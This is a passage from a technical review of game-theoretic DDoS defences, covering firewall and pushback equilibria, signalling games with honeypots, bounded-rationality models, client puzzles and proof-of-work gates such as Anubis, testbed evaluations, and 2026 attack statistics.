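In this payoff, θ weights the users' interests. When θ is one half, users count four times as much as attack traffic, but when it is one tenth, attack traffic counts more than twice as much as users. In the firewall example with 22 bots, a defender with this payoff would leave part of the link empty once θ fell below about a third. Having more bots in the traffic doesn't make users matter less. The belief should help the defender decide which packets to drop, but in this model it doesn't, because pushback treats all traffic to the attacked site alike.

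Liu and colleagues simulated 11 pushback settings against up to 40 attacks for each level of user traffic. Within the range they tried, the attacker's payoff depended on the number of bots but little on the total attack rate or the traffic pattern. They found 42 equilibria, treating payoffs within 0.5% of each other as equal, and counted how often each kind of attack appeared. When pushback grouped traffic by destination alone, the attacks in half the equilibria had an exponential traffic pattern, so they concluded that attackers would probably favour it.

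Counting equilibria doesn't support that conclusion. With the chosen weights and θ at one half, the defender's payoff is exactly 0.4 minus half the attacker's, so for any given behaviour by the user, the contest is equivalent to a zero-sum game. All its equilibria therefore give the attacker the same payoff, apart from the 0.5% tolerance, and an attack that appears in ten of them is no more attractive than one that appears once. This equivalence also rules out Liu and colleagues' suggestion that attackers prefer smaller floods because the game isn't zero-sum.

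Their results on spare capacity are more useful. When users normally needed 5% of the link, they lost less than 5% of their packets whatever the attacker did, but when they needed 25%, they lost about 30%. A larger simulation, with over 1,000 hosts and 200 bots, produced much the same pattern of payoffs and equilibria.

An operator can also do the calculation before an attack. *An Intrusion Detection and Prevention System for DDoS Attacks* (2021) computes equilibrium strategies and stores them in a database, where the system can look up a defence. In simulations, the system had a detection rate above 80% and a false-alarm rate of 6%.

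### When neither side knows what the other has spent

*Optimal Defense Strategies for DDoS Defender Using Bayesian Game Model* treats the attacker's and the defender's budgets as private. It sets out two problems that defenders usually face when choosing defence measures. It solves them with nonlinear programming, a family of methods for finding the best value of a function that need not be a straight line, and searches the permutations of defence policies for the one with the highest payoff for the defender.

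In the firewall example, suppose first that the defender doesn't know how many bots the attacker already owns. The number is equally likely to be 10 or 31, and the attacker sends 5,000 Mbps in total either way. The defender must set the firewall's midpoint before the attack and can't change it. As with the attacker who alternated between these two botnets, the best choice is 344 Mbps, and users receive 775 Mbps on average. This remains the best choice until the chance of the larger botnet reaches about 70%. By 75%, the best choice is 65 Mbps, the setting for 31 bots.

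If the defender could wait and adjust the midpoint to the actual attack, users would average 875 Mbps. Knowing the attacker's budget in advance therefore gains users at most 100 Mbps here, and nothing if the firewall adjusts itself quickly.

Now suppose that the attacker is the uncertain one. With probability q, the defender has bought enough extra capacity to absorb the whole flood, in which case the attacker pays for the bots and gets nothing. The expected payoff from m bots, at a price of c each, is

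(1 − q)(L − D) − c·m,

where L − D is the user traffic denied on an ordinary link. Dividing by 1 − q shows that the attacker should behave as if each bot cost c/(1 − q). If the true price is equivalent to 12 Mbps of denied traffic, an attacker who is sure that the link is ordinary uses 31 bots. At q = 37% the effective price is 19 and the best number falls to 24. Above about 40%, no attack is worth mounting.

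A defender who hasn't bought extra capacity gets some protection from those who have, as long as attackers can't tell them apart. But if too many defenders rely on this, attacks become worthwhile again. If the extra capacity costs as much as losing 100 Mbps of user traffic, about 40% of defenders buy it in equilibrium. Attackers then flood about 22% of the time, using 23 bots, which is just often enough for the purchase to break even.

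*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) models a company that chooses between 0 and 100 gigabits per second of cloud protection, and a competitor that can see the choice before deciding whether to attack. The company doesn't know how large an attack would be, so the model gives the size a probability distribution whose parameters are also uncertain, within ranges taken from past attacks.

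If visible protection deters attackers, a well-protected company should advertise it. Attackers may then take silence as a sign of weakness, which gives unprotected companies a reason to bluff.

### A real server that poses as a decoy

A 2016 signalling game models this kind of bluffing, with the defender as the player who has a private type. Nature makes the server either real or a honeypot, and the defender sends a true or false signal about which it is. The attacker sees the signal and chooses to attack, observe or leave.

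In the worked example, a successful attack does 4,000 units of damage, which also count as the attacker's gain, and costs the attacker 600. Attacking therefore pays if the server has at least a 15% chance of being real. Observing costs 30 and gains 80 against a real server, so it pays only above 37.5%, where attacking pays much more. The attacker never observes in equilibrium. (At the stated attack rate, the printed conversion from lost service to damage gives 3,200 units, not 4,000, which would raise the threshold from 15% to about 19%.)

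Sending a false signal reduces the defender's payoff by 50. A real server disguised as a decoy also serves its customers less well, and a decoy disguised as a real server has to pass genuine customers on to another machine. The next table gives four of the equilibria that follow from the payoffs.

| What the attacker sees | Attacker's reply | When this is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds signal truthfully | Attack real servers, leave decoys | A real server would lose at least 3,950 in service by posing as a decoy, and a decoy would gain too little from luring an attacker |
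| Both kinds signal truthfully | Leave both | An attack costs more than it gains |
| Both kinds look real | Attack | At least 15% of servers are real, disguise would cost a real server at least 3,950, and luring attackers is worthwhile for a decoy |
| Both kinds look like decoys | Leave | Fewer than 15% are real, disguise costs a real server less than 3,950, and decoys gain too little from luring attackers |

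The last case also requires the attacker to believe that any server that looked real would probably be worth attacking. Otherwise, a real server could safely drop its disguise.

With these costs, neither kind of defender disguises itself when the attacker's rate is below roughly half the server's service rate. As the two rates get closer, both kinds start to send the same signal. The outcome then depends on the share of servers that are real. Attackers mostly stay away when it is one in ten and mostly attack when it is nine in ten.

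This deception is awkward to use when the defender doesn't know which senders are bots. To disguise a real server as a decoy, the defender makes the server appear to slow down, as if the attack had worked, and has to show the same slow service to its users. An attacker may also be able to expose a decoy with a simple script that measures its response times.

A bigger difficulty in applying the game to a bottleneck link is that flooding a decoy also cuts off any real server that shares the link, so the attacker doesn't need to know which is which. The decoy would have to sit behind a separate link to draw any of the flood away.

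### Players who reason only a few steps

All these equilibria require players to predict what the other side will do, given what that side expects of them. Herbert Simon criticised this assumption of perfect rationality in the 1950s and proposed bounded rationality instead. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) traces the use of bounded rationality in many kinds of security game.

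One alternative is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. *Cyber-Physical Security* (2013), which uses this method for an attacker and a defender of a control system, argues that people don't evaluate every combination of both sides' policies. The method is also easier to compute, because a level-k player treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed, so the modeller solves one ordinary optimisation problem at a time.

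In the four-cell game, suppose a level-0 attacker always attacks. The level-1 defender filters, the level-2 attacker stays quiet, the level-3 defender turns the filter off, and the level-4 attacker attacks again. These choices still follow the cycle that rules out an equilibrium in fixed choices, but each player stops reasoning after a set number of steps.

Cognitive hierarchy models are a little more realistic, because players expect to meet opponents at several lower levels. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual formula. A level-k player believes that the opponent is at level h, where h is below k, with probability

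g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + … + f(k − 1)], where f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h!.

The parameter τ (unrelated to the firewall threshold of the same name) controls the level of sophistication that players expect in others. If τ is 2, a level-2 player believes that a third of opponents are at level 0 and two thirds at level 1.

A 2012 framework applies limited-depth reasoning to DDoS. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and the probabilities that link them, so it can include several unknowns at once. The modeller can also give each side a different level of sophistication. The experiments covered attacks on one or several layers of defence and examined how the two sides' decisions together determined the outcome.

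*Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (2012) builds similar games from a Bayesian network with payoffs attached, and points out that level-k players need not have correct beliefs about each other. An equilibrium requires each player to have correct expectations of the other, which is a lot to assume when the two sides may face each other only once.

Level-k reasoning also avoids having to choose among 42 equilibria, because it usually gives a single prediction. But that prediction depends on the level-0 rule and the number of steps, both of which the modeller has to supply. If the level-0 attacker in the four-cell game stayed quiet instead of attacking, every later prediction would reverse. *Cyber-Physical Security* acknowledges that the level-0 rules are assumptions.

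For a flood, the level-0 rule is at least easy to imagine, since many attackers may just run a program at its default rate. *Bounded Reasoning* treats its automated attacker as level 0 because the program doesn't reason about the defender's strategy, even though it learns from experience. The paper calls this an assumption of the model and doesn't claim that its players' recorded behaviour proves their level.

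*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes a defender who runs into Harsanyi's infinite regress while estimating the attacker's payoffs and beliefs. The defender has to stop on reaching a guess that they lack the information to put probabilities on. A firewall operator might reach that point quite soon, because they may have some idea of what bots cost but hardly any idea of what an attacker thinks the operator believes about that cost.

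### When an equilibrium strategy is still a safe choice

The usual reply to these criticisms is that a defender doesn't need to predict the attacker. In the four-cell game, a defender who filters four times in five loses 16 on average whether the attacker always attacks or always stays quiet, so the average loss doesn't depend on how the attacker reasons.

A defender who knows how the attacker thinks can do better than the equilibrium strategy. If the attacker always attacks, for example, permanent filtering reduces the loss to zero. *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016) makes the same point for a defender who assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible levels of thinking, since the best reply given those probabilities can differ from the equilibrium strategy.

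But the defender may get the level wrong, which *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2025) calls a cognitive mismatch. If the attacker has anticipated permanent filtering and stays quiet, the defender loses 20. Suppose that some attackers always attack and the rest stay quiet. Compared with the equilibrium strategy, permanent filtering leaves the defender 16 better off against an attacker who always attacks and 4 worse off against one who stays quiet, so it does better on average if more than one attacker in five always attacks. A defender with little evidence about this proportion has more to gain than to lose by filtering permanently, but a cautious one could reasonably stay with the equilibrium strategy.

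This reply holds in zero-sum games. It also holds in games where the defender's payoff falls in fixed proportion as the attacker's rises, because these are equivalent to zero-sum games. Liu and colleagues' game meets this condition when θ is one half, but not when θ is one tenth.

The four-cell game no longer qualifies if the defender counts only the traffic that users lose, and not the attacker's spending. The defender then loses 100 from an unfiltered attack and 20 from filtering, whether or not there is an attack. The attacker's payoffs stay the same. The equilibrium probabilities don't change, and the defender's average loss in equilibrium is 20. But if the attacker always attacks, a defender who keeps using the equilibrium probabilities loses 36 on average. A defender who always left the filter on would never lose more than 20.

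## Charging every sender when attackers cannot be told apart

When about 83 bots each send at the users' rate of 60 Mbps, the firewall can't tell bots from users by rate, and no choice of midpoint helps. The defender can still require every sender to give up something in exchange for service, in an amount that users will accept and attackers won't. Collecting money from strangers in a fraction of a second is awkward, so most proposals require computation instead.

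The server answers each request with a client puzzle and does nothing more until the sender returns a solution. In a typical puzzle, the server supplies a text, and the sender must find a number that makes the hash of the text and number together start with a set number of binary zeros. A hash function is a scrambling calculation that nobody knows how to reverse, so senders can only use trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected work. The server can check an answer by computing a few hashes.

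Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring email senders to do computational work in 1992, and Juels and Brainard later designed puzzles to defend against floods of connection requests. According to the survey *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019), most schemes set the difficulty by a single measure, such as server load, and it was still an open question whether client puzzles were viable.

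Puzzles protect a server's memory and processing time but not the link in front of it, because a bot can ignore the puzzle and keep sending. In *Mitigating Bandwidth-Exhaustion Attacks using Congestion Puzzles*, Wang and Reiter therefore have routers in the network jointly impose and check the puzzles. In the games that follow, the scarce resource is the number of requests a server can answer.

### The range of workable prices

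Suppose that a puzzle takes s seconds on any machine and users will wait up to t seconds. The attacker gains g from each request that the server accepts, and a second of a bot's time costs the attacker k. Users pay if s < t, and the attack loses money if k·s > g, so the price works when

g/k < s < t.

If bots compute f times as fast as users' machines, the lower limit rises to f·g/k.

In an invented example, an online shop's server has room for 800 more requests a second. A rival values an hour's outage at $10 and can rent machines for 5 cents an hour each. Without a puzzle, the rival can overload the server for 10 cents by renting two machines that each send 500 requests a second. With a puzzle that takes 0.4 seconds, each machine can complete only 2.5 requests a second, so the rival needs 320 machines and would spend $16 to gain $10. The lower limit on the puzzle time here is 0.25 seconds,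 so the 0.4-second puzzle deters the rival and is usable if customers will tolerate the delay.

Suppose the rival already controls 10,000 stolen computers. Using them costs the rival almost nothing, so making the puzzle harder can't make the attack unprofitable. It can still limit how many requests they make, but to hold 10,000 machines to 800 requests a second, the puzzle would have to take 12.5 seconds. In general, if the server has room for C more requests a second and the puzzle takes t seconds, the defence can hold off at most C·t bots, which is 320 in this example, where t is 0.4.

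*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) does this calculation for email. It assumes that a spammer who buys computers spends about $1 a day on each and wants another $1 in profit. Earning 0.1 cents per message, the spammer must send 2,000 messages a day from each machine, so a puzzle has to take more than 43 seconds to keep profit below that target. An average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, so it had time to solve a puzzle that long for each one. But if spammers had a million stolen machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would take a 346-second puzzle.

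Averages also hide heavy senders. In one day's logs from a large British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that puzzles in this range of difficulty would stop between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers from sending their normal email. Measured by the hour, the figure was between 5% and 13%, because many people switch on a computer just before they use it. In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton later summed up the problem by saying that attackers have more computers than legitimate users.

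### Setting the price from the users' side

Noureddine, Başar and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Client Puzzles for State Exhaustion Attacks Resilience*, are more optimistic about connection floods. In their game, the server first announces that each request requires ℓ hashes, and users then decide how many requests to make (an order of moves known as a Stackelberg game). A user who makes x requests gets a benefit of w·log(1 + x), but must compute ℓ·x hashes and suffers some delay.

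If the delay is small, the user's best choice is x = w/ℓ − 1. The user's total work is then w − ℓ, which rises as the price falls. The server in this model wants users to do as much work as possible, so it lowers the price until their requests fill its capacity. With capacity for α requests per user, the price is

ℓ = w/(α + 1).

Noureddine and colleagues set w to the number of hashes a machine can do in 400 milliseconds, a delay that usability research suggests won't interrupt a train of thought. Their test machines averaged 140,630 hashes in that time, and α was 1.1, so the formula gives about 67,000. They report a puzzle with two parts of 17 bits each, which takes about 131,000 hashes or 0.37 seconds. Two parts of 16 bits would be much closer to the formula's result. In their tests, 16 bits gave users slightly better average throughput, while 17 bits cut the attackers' completed connections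 from 30 to 22 a second.

Noureddine and colleagues deliberately leave attackers out of the formula because a server cannot measure what they want. The price therefore stays below what an average user will tolerate, but it may be too low to deter the botnet the server actually faces.

It was high enough in their experiments, where ten bots attempted 5,000 connections a second against a server with 15 users. Users got nothing through without puzzles, but about 40% of their normal throughput with them. Ten average machines can solve about 27 such puzzles a second, so the measured 22 is plausible. To complete all 5,000 connections a second, the attacker would need roughly 200 times as many machines. Those 2,000 bots would cost only $180 at the nine cents each in Kang and colleagues' old market data.

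Small devices would struggle to join such an attack. The Raspberry Pi computers that Noureddine and colleagues measured would need 1.8 to 2.6 seconds per puzzle. A customer with an equally slow device would wait just as long, because everyone gets the same puzzle.

### Fallah's puzzle game

*A Puzzle-Based Defense Strategy Against Flooding Attacks Using Game Theory* (Fallah, 2010) describes a game that repeats indefinitely, in which the defender chooses how difficult each puzzle is. *Game Theoretic Resistance to Denial of Service Attacks Using Hidden Difficulty Puzzles* (Narasimhan, Varadarajan and Pandu Rangan) restates and extends this game. The attacker sees the puzzle and then solves it, sends a random answer or quits. The attacker's payoff is the server time that the request uses up, minus the attacker's computing time. The defender wants the reverse, but also gives some weight to sparing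 users the work of solving puzzles.

Suppose that serving a request takes 10 milliseconds, and that making a puzzle and checking an answer take half a millisecond each. The defender has an easy puzzle that takes 4 milliseconds to solve and a hard one that takes 20. With these invented figures, the attacker's payoffs are:

| Puzzle | Solve it | Send a random answer | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
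| Hard | −9 | 1 | 0.5 |

The attacker solves easy puzzles but guesses at hard ones, because solving a hard puzzle takes longer than the 10 milliseconds of server time it would use up. A user who wants the page is willing to spend 20 milliseconds. The defender's only reason to send easy puzzles is to spare users effort. If the defender gives that effort a weight of about 27%, the two puzzles are equally good for the defender, and there is an equilibrium in which the defender picks between them at random.

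That equilibrium doesn't necessarily stop the flood. If the attacker sends 1,000 requests a second and half the puzzles are easy, the server has to serve 500, but it can handle only 100. To leave any capacity for users, the defender must make fewer than one puzzle in ten easy.

In the repeated game, the defender can do better by threatening punishment. For example, the defender could send only easy puzzles as long as the attacker solves no more than one in ten and guesses at the rest, which gives the attacker an average payoff of 1.6 per round. If the attacker solves more, the defender sends only hard puzzles for a while, which reduces the attacker's payoff to 1 per round. An attacker who solves a puzzle out of turn gains 6 at once but loses 0.6 in each round of punishment, so a patient attacker will keep to the arrangement if the punishment lasts somewhat more than ten rounds.

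A botnet operator seems unlikely to keep to such an arrangement. Unlabelled senders make it harder to enforce, because the defender can't tell whether a correct answer came from a bot or a user, and users get hard puzzles too during the punishment. Narasimhan and colleagues also point out that a server may have to send the next puzzle before it receives an answer to the last one, whereas the theory assumes that each side knows the other's past moves.

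Fallah's last strategy is for distributed attacks from an unknown number of sources. The number matters because more machines can solve more puzzles. In the example, 20 stolen computers could solve 1,000 hard puzzles a second, and an attacker who doesn't mind using their time would do so. To keep the answers from m such machines within the server's capacity, the hard puzzle must take each machine at least 10·m milliseconds, which is 0.2 seconds for 20 machines and 10 seconds for 1,000. A defender who doesn't know m could raise the difficulty until the number of correct answers fits the server's capacity, much as the repaired firewall lowers its midpoint until traffic fits the link. However, users may give up before the difficulty reaches that level.

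Narasimhan and colleagues also make each attack request take more work by hiding the puzzle's difficulty, so the attacker has to start solving a puzzle before finding out that it is hard. If half the puzzles are easy, this cuts the attacker's average payoff in the example from 4 to 2. But to keep the same weight on users' effort, the hard puzzle has to take about 31 milliseconds instead of 20, which raises a user's average work from 12 milliseconds to 17.

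### Paying with repeated requests

A server can also make every sender use bandwidth to get served. In *Playing Defense by Offense*, Lukyanenko, Mazalov and colleagues (2010) propose that a server first serve whoever has sent the most requests. Users keep resending their requests until they get a reply. An attacker who uses a false source address never receives the reply, so doesn't know when to stop. An attacker who changes address too soon leaves each false address behind the users in the queue, and one who waits too long wastes requests on an address the server has already dealt with.

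In the mathematical version, the two players are the attacker, who chooses how long to keep each identity, and the server, which chooses how fast to work. Users arrive at rate λ and each request takes time τ to serve, so the server has spare capacity of 1/τ − λ. Users wait longer the longer the attacker keeps each identity, but the attacker also needs enough identities to keep the server busy. The attacker's best choice is therefore to keep each one for

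θ = 1/(1/τ − λ).

A faster server shortens users' waits but costs more. Lukyanenko and colleagues found numerically that the best τ is about 0.5 when one user arrives per unit of time and the server costs 1/τ. At that value, the server can serve users about twice as fast as they arrive.

They also simulated 100 bots against a server that could answer ten requests a second. When each bot sent 100 requests a second, users fared worst if the bots kept each identity for about 900 requests. Simple arithmetic suggests a similar number, since 10,000 attack requests a second compete for ten replies, or 1,000 requests per reply. A user sending 100 requests a second would need about nine seconds to send 900, and all the plotted waits were under 14 seconds. In an ordinary first-come, first-served queue, a user who arrived one second into the attack would wait 999 seconds.

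As with puzzles, the number of requests a user must send depends on the attacker's total resources divided by the server's capacity. The queue sets this number automatically, so the defender doesn't have to estimate the size of the botnet. But the scheme works best against false addresses. A bot that uses its real address gets the reply and can stop at once, so it sends no more requests than a user, although the server admits each identity only once. Hundreds of repeated requests per user would also worsen congestion on a full link. Lukyanenko and colleagues suggest that routers could count the requests and forward only the totals.

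### Proof-of-work gates on websites

Since 2025, many websites have used Anubis, a free program that makes visitors solve a hash puzzle, to keep out automated scrapers that collect data for AI companies. Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* quotes a count of nearly 200,000 downloads within months of the program's release. A visitor needs to compute only about 65,000 hashes for a week's access. Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, solved one puzzle in 0.017 seconds and calculated that a free cloud machine could get access to 11,508 sites in about six minutes. Even so, an operator of two Finnish publishing services reports in *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB* that traffic fell by 60–70% after they installed Anubis, with no reports of real visitors being blocked.

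The likely reason is that many scrapers can't run the puzzle. Anubis's developer, Xe Iaso, writes in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the most common scrapers can't execute JavaScript, the language web pages use to run programs in a browser, and that any scraper set up to solve the puzzle gets through. Tests in early 2026 by Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, fit this account. Anubis stopped three simple download tools but none of the three browser-automation programs or six AI web agents they tried. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, instead require AI agents to solve word puzzles that force a language model to generate a lot of text. Solving the puzzles costs up to 9.2 times as much as creating them. An AI agent solved all the puzzles on their test site in two to five minutes,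 while human participants took 11 minutes to solve only some of them.

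## Simulation and testbed results, and how real attacks compare

Anubis runs on live websites, but researchers have tested the firewall games in simulators and laboratory networks. Most of these tests show only whether a filter helps users against an unchanging attack. To show that the attacker's and defender's choices form an equilibrium, researchers also have to measure what each side would have gained by choosing differently.

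### Wu and colleagues' simulation

Wu and colleagues tested their firewall in NS-3, another packet-level network simulator. Fifty users each sent 15 kilobits per second (kbps) over a 1 Mbps bottleneck link, which left a quarter of the link free. Between 5 and 50 attack nodes together sent another 5 Mbps. Wu and colleagues tried three midpoints, ran each case 30 times and measured how users and attack nodes divided the bandwidth.

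The next table gives calculations from their formulas, not simulation results. For each botnet, it uses the midpoint that just fills the link. Without a firewall, users would get 130 of their 750 kbps in every row.

| Attack nodes | Rate of each (kbps) | Midpoint that just fills the link (kbps) | Users' delivered traffic (kbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 853 | 750 |
| 10 | 500 | 353 | 749 |
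| 20 | 250 | 118 | 665 |
| 50 | 100 | 6 | 341 |
| about 333 | 15 | any | 130 |

In the range that Wu and colleagues simulated, the firewall can easily tell bots from users by their sending rates. Even with 50 bots, each one sends nearly seven times as fast as a user. The rates match only at about 333 bots, so the simulation doesn't include the attack that makes a rate-based firewall useless.

The best midpoint falls from 853 to 6 kbps as the number of nodes rises from 5 to 50. Three midpoints are enough to show that a setting helps against a particular botnet, but far too few to locate an equilibrium.

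The simulation also leaves out parts of the model. Every user sends at the same rate, so the results can't show what happens to an unusually fast user. Wu and colleagues didn't count lost users, although their worked example gives them the same weight as lost bandwidth. They also didn't measure the attacker's payoff, so the results can't show whether 50 nodes would be worth their price. The simulated network differs from the one in the worked example, so the simulation doesn't test the reported saddle point of 22 bots and a midpoint of 225 Mbps.

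The Illinois pushback study came closer to testing an equilibrium, because it measured both sides' payoffs for every combination of attack and defence. A similar grid for this firewall would take 3,000 runs, with 30 runs for each pairing of ten botnet sizes and ten midpoints. It would show whether the defender always gains from a stricter firewall, as the printed formulas imply.

### TCP traffic, shared machines and a working firewall

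Two of the same researchers, Roy and Shiva, worked with Bedi to extend the idea in a 2011 game for TCP traffic. They cover attacks from a single machine and from a botnet, calculate the Nash equilibrium, and simulate the defence to see whether it works. Including TCP is useful because the basic formulas overstate how much traffic TCP users get through.

A defence can work well in a simulation without being part of an equilibrium. Checking the attacker's side of the equilibrium would also require simulating the attacks that an attacker would avoid under the model and confirming that they earn less. Against TCP, these should include short bursts, which can repeatedly make users' programs slow down while the average attack rate stays low. *Distributed Pulse-Wave Simulator for DDoS Dataset Generation* (2025) describes a tool that could help. It builds attack scenarios in NS-3 and bases the ordinary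 traffic on public recordings of real networks.

Bedi and Shiva (2012), in *Securing cloud infrastructure against co-resident DoS attacks using game theoretic defense mechanisms*, moved the bottleneck inside a cloud provider's computer, where several customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that run on one physical machine) share a network channel. An attacker can use standard network tools to work out where a target's virtual machine probably runs, then congest the channel from another virtual machine on the same hardware. Bedi and Shiva measured congestion on the shared channel using a software router called Click on DETER, a public network for security experiments. The two-player game builds on these measurements. The cloud provider has an advantage over the defender in the original game because it knows which customer runs each virtual machine.

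Bedi, Shiva and Roy report the most complete test in *A game inspired defense mechanism against distributed denial of service attacks* (2014), where a botnet floods one or more links. They first simulated the game, then built a defence from working software and ran it on the same public testbed, by then called DeterLab. The Bro intrusion detection system monitors the traffic, a standard firewall filters it, Dummynet imitates the limits of a real link, and Iperf measures how much traffic gets through.

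Bedi and colleagues call the results promising in both simulation and the testbed. Running real software is a stronger test than solving equations, because a real firewall takes time to measure a flow and change its rules. But success on the testbed is evidence only about the filter. If the attacker follows the experimenter's script, the test can't show whether a different attack would have worked better, and artificial traffic is a poor substitute for users whose rates vary.

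Bedi, Roy and Shiva's next defence, in *Mitigating congestion based DoS attacks with an enhanced AQM technique* (2015), takes congestion into account, which the basic firewall did not. A router gives each flow a weighted fair share of its queue, adjusts to the current level of congestion, and keeps a record of which flows have looked malicious. They report that the scheme performed better in simulation than the other queueing methods they compared it with. It doesn't depend on an equilibrium.

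### The 2021 Bayesian detection system

*An Intrusion Detection and Prevention System for DDoS Attacks* uses a zero-sum signalling game, so it is closer to the models with sender types. In NS-3 simulations, the system had an 80% detection rate, a 6% false-alarm rate and a 90% "prevention rate". If the last figure means it stopped 90% of the attacks it detected, it stopped about 72% of all attacks.

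Suppose a detector this good protects the 2,000 Mbps link from the earlier examples, catching 80% of bots and wrongly flagging 6% of users, and the firewall blocks every flagged flow. During a 5,000 Mbps attack, users would receive about 1,060 of their 1,200 Mbps, compared with 387 Mbps without a filter. An 80% catch rate would also make attacking unprofitable under the payoffs of the hand-solved Bayesian game.

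But blocking flagged flows all the time would be a mistake. If 10 of 1,000 flows come from bots, the detector flags eight of them and about 59 flows from legitimate users. An operator could avoid most of the harm to these users by blocking flagged flows only when the link is full.

The detection and false-alarm rates measure how well the system sorted the simulated traffic, but they don't prove that the stored strategies were best replies, since a bot that behaved differently might have been more likely to get through.

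### How large and how long attacks are

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites and networks, stopped 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). These are floods of packets, which it counts separately from floods of web requests. Of the network-layer attacks, 98% stayed under 1 gigabit per second (Gbps), or 1,000 Mbps, and 96% lasted less than ten minutes.

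The attack in the worked example is unusually large. In the first half of the year, about 97% of the attacks Cloudflare stopped were under 500 Mbps. The example link has 800 Mbps to spare, so an attack of that size wouldn't congest it, and the best firewall setting would let everything through. But many targets are much weaker, and Cloudflare says 100 Mbps is enough to overwhelm a server or website.

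At the other extreme, Cloudflare counted 251 attacks above 1 terabit per second (Tbps), or a million Mbps, in the third quarter, about one attack in 72,500. It had counted 130 in the first quarter and 805 in the second. Cloudflare suggests that the fall may reflect police action against four large botnets earlier in the year, although the number of these attacks had risen sixfold in the meantime. The record attack in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* reached 31.4 Tbps.

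Operators report different trends in the number of attacks. Cloudflare's third-quarter count was three times as high as a year earlier. *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Netscout's count for the first half of 2026 rose by nearly a quarter. But *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the protection company Link11 saw 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the same half-year, though the strongest were more intense than before. Each company sees only its own customers and networks, so these figures are better evidence about the range of attacks than about the total number.

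In NETSCOUT's *Attacks on Demand*, attacks of a minute or less made up only 3.1% of attacks in the first half of 2026, but that was almost double the share in the previous half-year. Short attacks can also be very large, and Cloudflare has seen record-breaking ones that lasted only 35 seconds.

### Is there time to play?

Thirty-five seconds is too short for a person to respond and shorter than a single round in the Illinois study, but an automated defence can still make a few moves in that time. *EdgePoW* (2026) describes a system that makes senders solve puzzles when a server faces a flood of connection requests. Its tests show the drawbacks of reacting quickly.

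| Time the detector watches before it reacts | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Detects the flood in about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, but can wrongly raise the alarm up to 4.8% of the time |
| 3 seconds | No false alarms, but 1.1 million attack requests arrive first |
| 10 seconds | No false alarms, but 3.5 million arrive first |

After an attack began, senders needed a median of 3.1 seconds and three attempts to reach the harder puzzle. If this delay is in addition to the three seconds needed to detect the flood, each change takes about six seconds, so a 35-second attack allows about five changes. Five changes are enough to tighten a filter, but too few to learn an opponent's mixed strategy from how often they choose each action.

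The static game therefore describes most attacks better than the repeated one does. Both sides set up their programs in advance, and the attack ends before either has learned much. The static game doesn't explain how each side came to expect the other's choices, though. They could learn some of this between attacks, especially a company like Cloudflare, which handles about 8,200 an hour. But those attacks come from many people with different aims, so a frequency calculated across all of them may be a poor guide to the next one.

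A few attacks do last long enough for repeated play. Mirai is a family of malicious software that infects household and office devices. The longest Mirai attack that Cloudflare recorded in the third quarter ran for 49.7 hours, enough for nearly 3,600 rounds of 50 seconds.

Short attacks also do harm that the firewall games omit. Cloudflare warns that a brief burst can disrupt routing and cause failures that take hours or days to fix. A payoff that counts only the traffic lost during the flood would therefore assign almost no harm to a 35-second attack.

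### Where the congestion occurs

In the firewall games, the firewall can process any amount of traffic and only the link behind it fills up. Real firewalls often fail before the link fills up. Pogorelec reports that firewalls and load balancers (devices that share requests among servers) can run out of resources before the network runs out of bandwidth. Floods of billions of packets per second have also overwhelmed router components called line cards, cutting off customers who weren't under attack.

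A flood of tiny packets can have a modest bit rate and still exhaust a device that has to examine each one. The drop function uses only the bit rate, so it could give such a flow a low drop share. Measuring packets per second instead would help, but only if the firewall had enough capacity to count them.

The link in front of the firewall is another possible bottleneck. If a company's connection carries 2,000 Mbps, a 1 Tbps flood is 500 times its capacity. Most of the flood never reaches a firewall on the company's premises, so someone upstream has to remove it. Labovitz (2025), in *Botnets, Proxies, and the New Era of Hyper-Scale Attacks*, recommends filtering at several places, including the edges of providers' networks and the exchange points where networks connect.

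Providers applied mitigation to only 23% of the attacks in Netscout's figures for the first half of 2026. Pogorelec explains that they often prioritize their shared equipment and sell protection to individual customers as a separate service. The provider and the customer may therefore want different settings, whereas the games have a single defender.

An attack can also congest the network it comes from. NETSCOUT's *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026) describes outbound floods of more than 1 Tbps from hijacked equipment in customers' homes and offices. These floods harm the customers' own internet provider even though they are aimed at someone else, so the provider has its own reason to stop them. It is also better placed than the target to find the hijacked machines.

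### Spreading traffic over many destinations

Carpet-bombing attacks send traffic to many addresses in one network, so that no single address receives enough to raise an alarm. They made up 4.5% of attacks in Netscout's data for the first half of 2026, up from 4.0% a year earlier.

This method lets an attacker avoid the cost of extra bots in the firewall game. A bot that sends 227 Mbps can divide it among 256 destination addresses and send less than 1 Mbps to each. A firewall that measures each sender's traffic to each address separately would record 256 very slow flows from one bot. If the bot keeps the same source address, the firewall can recover its true rate by adding up all the traffic from that address to the network.

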